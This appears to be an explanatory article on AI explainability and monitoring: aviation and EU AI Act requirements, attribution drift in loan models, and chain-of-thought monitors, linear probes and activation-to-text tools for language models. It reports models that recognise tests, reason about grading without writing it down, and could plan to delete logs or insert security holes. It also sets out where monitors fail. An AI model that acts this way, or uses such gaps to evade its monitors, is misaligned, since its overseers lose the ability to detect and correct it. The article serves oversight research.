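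EASA treats explainability as two separate requirements because its two audiences need different things. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need information about how the model works and records of what it did, and an investigator can spend a month analysing an attribution. Pilots and air traffic controllers need explanations they can use in the time they have, which may be only a few seconds during a landing.

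The paper also accepts that developers may not always be able to understand the "black box" well enough. They then have to limit the remaining risk in another way, for example with a conventional backup system that takes over if the network's output is implausible. Such a backup needs no explanation of the network. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal for turning these ideas into rules.

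### What the AI Act asks of providers

The EU leaves aircraft to its aviation law, but for other high-risk systems the AI Act puts duties on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed. Three of them concern explanation and monitoring:

| Article | Duty | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output | 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
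| 14 | Design it so that people can oversee it, understand its limits, and override or stop it | The same |
| 72 | Collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, and check that it still complies | 2 August 2026, but see below |

Last July's postponement did not apply to Article 72, but the article probably has little force until the rules that classify systems as high-risk start to apply. The same is true of the individual right to an explanation in Article 86.

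Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", and it does not prescribe a method of explanation. A provider could plausibly comply by publishing error rates for different groups of people and a guide to reading the score.

Article 14 demands more, since overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. Adding heatmaps would be weak evidence of compliance, because they did little to reduce the harm from biased models in Jabbour's experiment. To show that oversight works, a provider would have to plant wrong outputs and count how many the overseers catch.

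### Changes in average attributions

For a loan model, outcomes analysis is slow because it can take years to learn who defaults. Attributions are available the same day, so a bank can average each input's attribution over a month of applicants and compare it with earlier months.

Take last year's average applicant (income 50, debt 10) as the baseline, and suppose that 1,000 people apply each month. In a normal month, the average attribution of both inputs is close to zero. Now the scanning software starts to read one debt in fifty as ten times its true size. If the 20 people concerned really owe 10 on average, their files list about 100. This adds 1.8 to the average debt for the month and moves its average attribution to

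−0.8 × 1.8 = −1.44

To judge whether that shift is large, the bank needs to know how much the average varies by chance. If debts have a standard deviation of 8, their attributions have a standard deviation of 6.4, and an average over 1,000 people has a standard error of 6.4 / √1,000, or about 0.2. The shift is seven times the standard error. Outcomes analysis might never have found this fault, because it harms applicants the bank refuses, who have no loan to repay or default on.

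If the bank raises an alarm whenever an average moves by more than two standard errors, each stable input will trigger a false alarm in about 5% of months. With 20 independent stable inputs, the bank will get at least one false alarm in 64% of months. A limit of three standard errors reduces the 64% to about 5% and would still catch the scanning fault.

Other alarms come from real but harmless changes. An advertising campaign might attract applicants who owe 11.8 on average, which also moves the average attribution by −1.44, although the model may score these people accurately. The individual files show the difference, because the scanning fault produces 20 attributions of around −72, while the campaign lowers a great many slightly.

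The method also misses some failures. If a recession makes debt riskier while applicants' finances stay the same, the attributions don't change, because they reflect only the model and its inputs, not whether its predictions are still accurate. If the bank recalculates the baseline every month from that month's applicants, the average attributions in this formula are always zero, even when the data changes.

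With a formula this simple, tracking the average debt would have provided the same warning, because the attribution is just the difference in debt multiplied by a constant. Attributions are more useful when there are hundreds of interacting inputs. Changes in inputs that hardly affect the score get small attributions, and all attributions are measured in points of the score, so changes in different inputs can be compared.

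### Monitoring language models

Developers monitor what a language model does and writes when it works as an agent, because it has no short list of inputs to average. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A monitor looks for mistakes and for unauthorised actions or strategies. If it finds any, it can trigger an automatic safeguard or call in a person.

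A black-box monitor, usually another language model, reads only the monitored model's text and actions. If that text includes the chain of thought, the monitor can sometimes act before any harm occurs. For example, an agent may state its plan to delete a log several steps before it issues the command. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called monitoring the chain of thought a unique opportunity for AI safety, but recommended using it alongside other methods because some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. They also warned that this opportunity may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. For instance, rewarding a model in training for harmless-looking reasoning might make its reasoning look harmless but reveal less.

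A white-box monitor reads the model's activations. The simplest is the linear probe, a weighted sum that raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations at one point in the text, and w₁ to wₙ are weights chosen in training so that the score separates labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. With activations of 2, −1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.6, −0.4 and 1, the score is 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 2.1. If the threshold is 1.5, the probe raises an alarm. Real probes have thousands of terms, but they need almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the activations.

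Probes need little computation, which matters because violations are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations break the rules, and that a probe flags 90% of these and 1% of the others. It flags 90 violations and 9,999 compliant conversations, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A language model then reads only the flagged conversations, about 1% of the total. If it also flags 90% of the violations and 1% of the rest, it passes on 81 violations and about 100 false alarms, few enough for people to investigate. Together the two monitors miss 19 violations, and they would miss more if the language model were less accurate on the hard cases that reach it.

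OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layered monitoring the company uses for its internal use of its models. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews what they flag, an agent that investigates, an automated investigation and a response by people. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. It also audits current traffic, and only this check might reveal a kind of violation nobody thought to simulate.

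### Google DeepMind's comparison

People can often name the features of a sparse autoencoder, but not the weights of a probe, so a monitor built from a few named features seemed likely to be easier to understand. In 2024, a note on Anthropic's research site Transformer Circuits reported that classifiers built on such features could compete with probes on raw activations at recognising harmful prompts about biological weapons. But it described raw activations as a strong baseline, and possibly the better choice where accuracy matters most.

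In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the idea on a more demanding task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to Gemma 2, an open model with nine billion parameters. They trained on 4,046 examples. To test on unfamiliar prompts, they used another 3,850 examples from different datasets, including disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that looked harmful. They had expected a handful of features to generalise better than a full probe, which can pick up any accidental pattern in the training examples.

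The results went the other way:

| Monitor | Examples like the training data | Unfamiliar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Good | Distinctly worse |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit even the training examples | Much worse |

Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap to the probe. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the autoencoder discards some of the information needed.

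Smith and colleagues could not tell why. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the autoencoder is working properly and the probe succeeds by combining many concepts. Alternatively, the model may have the concept and the autoencoder may fail to learn it. The difference hardly matters for monitoring, but it does matter to anyone who hopes to use the probe to find out what the model represents as harmful.

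The autoencoder did help reveal that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with brackets. The researchers removed these differences before training the probes. Otherwise, the probes could have learned to rely on formatting, and their near-perfect results might have been worse. The researchers thought they could have found the problem by simpler means with more time.

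Other groups had similar disappointments at about the same time, and Google DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. On 1 December 2025 the team announced a wider change of direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from reverse-engineering networks to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, with progress measured on tasks researchers can test today. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), from DeepMind's alignment researchers, lists the work's aims as auditing models for misalignment, improving control and monitoring, and speeding up other safety research.

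In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses when researchers don't know what is going on in a model, but that simpler tools work better when they already know which concept they want to detect or change. Researchers usually start debugging and audits without knowing what to look for. But a safety standard specifies in advance what the monitor has to find, which favours simpler tools such as probes.

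*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that judging interpretability and black-box methods by the same benchmark will crowd out understanding of the models. It argues that interpretability methods require more resources, so the work that survives will be whatever scores well, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. The objection carries weight for audits, where a high score on a known task doesn't reveal the cause of a new incident. It carries less weight for compliance monitoring, because anyone deciding whether to rely on a monitor needs its detection and false alarm rates, which a benchmark measures.

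### When the written reasoning reveals less

Chain-of-thought monitors worked well for hard tasks partly because models needed to reason in writing to complete them, but that need is shrinking. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

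A harmless-looking chain of thought is weaker evidence of safety if the model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, though this ability does not show that the model conceals anything. Suppose one task in a thousand involves a harmful plan, and 95% of such plans show up in the written reasoning. If the reasoning looks clean, the chance of a harmful plan falls to about one in 20,000. If only 60% show up, the chance falls to only about one in 2,500, eight times as high, even though the monitor reads the same text.

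This was one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction, much as DeepMind did. The team's main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact, but this proved difficult. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has turned to research that should help safety work immediately or within six to 18 months, mainly monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

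Translating activations into text has proved easier, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production. These tools can detect reasoning that a chain-of-thought monitor misses because the model never wrote it down. Before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoder on transcripts from the model's training and found unwritten reasoning about how its work would be graded.

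Anthropic does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. The autoencoder's descriptions, for example, contain invented details. A researcher studying one transcript has time to check a suspicion by other means, but a monitor that stops an agent has to act on each description as it arrives, so a single false one is enough to cause a false alarm. Omissions are harder to detect than false alarms, because nobody may ever notice that a description left out a harmful plan.

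### Is an alarm an explanation?

People often count monitors that read activations as explainable AI, since they come from the same research. But monitors differ widely in how much they reveal about why a model behaved as it did:

| Monitor | What an alarm contains | What the person who receives it still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution drift | Which input's influence has changed, and by how much | Whether the data are wrong or the applicants are different |
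| Chain-of-thought monitor | The passage that caused concern | Whether the passage is faithful |
| Linear probe | A score above the threshold | Nearly everything |
| Activations translated into text | A description in words | Whether the description is true |

The probe's score of 2.1 means that the activations resemble those from examples someone labelled harmful. The score can be split into contributions of 1.2, 0.4 and 0.5, just as a loan score can be split into contributions from income and debt. But while an applicant understands income and debt, nobody can interpret "activation 1 contributed 1.2". If the probe scores each word, it can at least show where in the conversation the score was highest.

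A probe can become part of an explanation if an experiment shows that what it detects affects the model's behaviour. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment, the model scored 0%, according to Nanda. That score would meet any standard based on outcomes, but Sonnet had recognised the tests. The researchers took the difference between its activations for a prompt that announced a test and one that announced a real user, and subtracted it while the model worked. Sonnet then seemed to stop recognising the tests, so they could try to measure its misalignment again. A linear probe can measure this kind of direction in the activations, but the evidence about why the model had behaved so well comes from changing the direction and observing the result.

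For many standards, it matters little that a probe gives a score without a reason. A probe that holds suspicious requests for review needs known error rates and a fast reviewer, and a false alarm delays the user only briefly. The reason matters more when the response is more drastic. Nanda gives the example of a model caught putting a serious security hole into important monitoring code. The model might have been confused, and he doesn't expect a proper response unless someone can make a rigorous case for what happened and why. A probe's score could prompt that investigation, but a company is unlikely to withdraw its main product because of a score alone.
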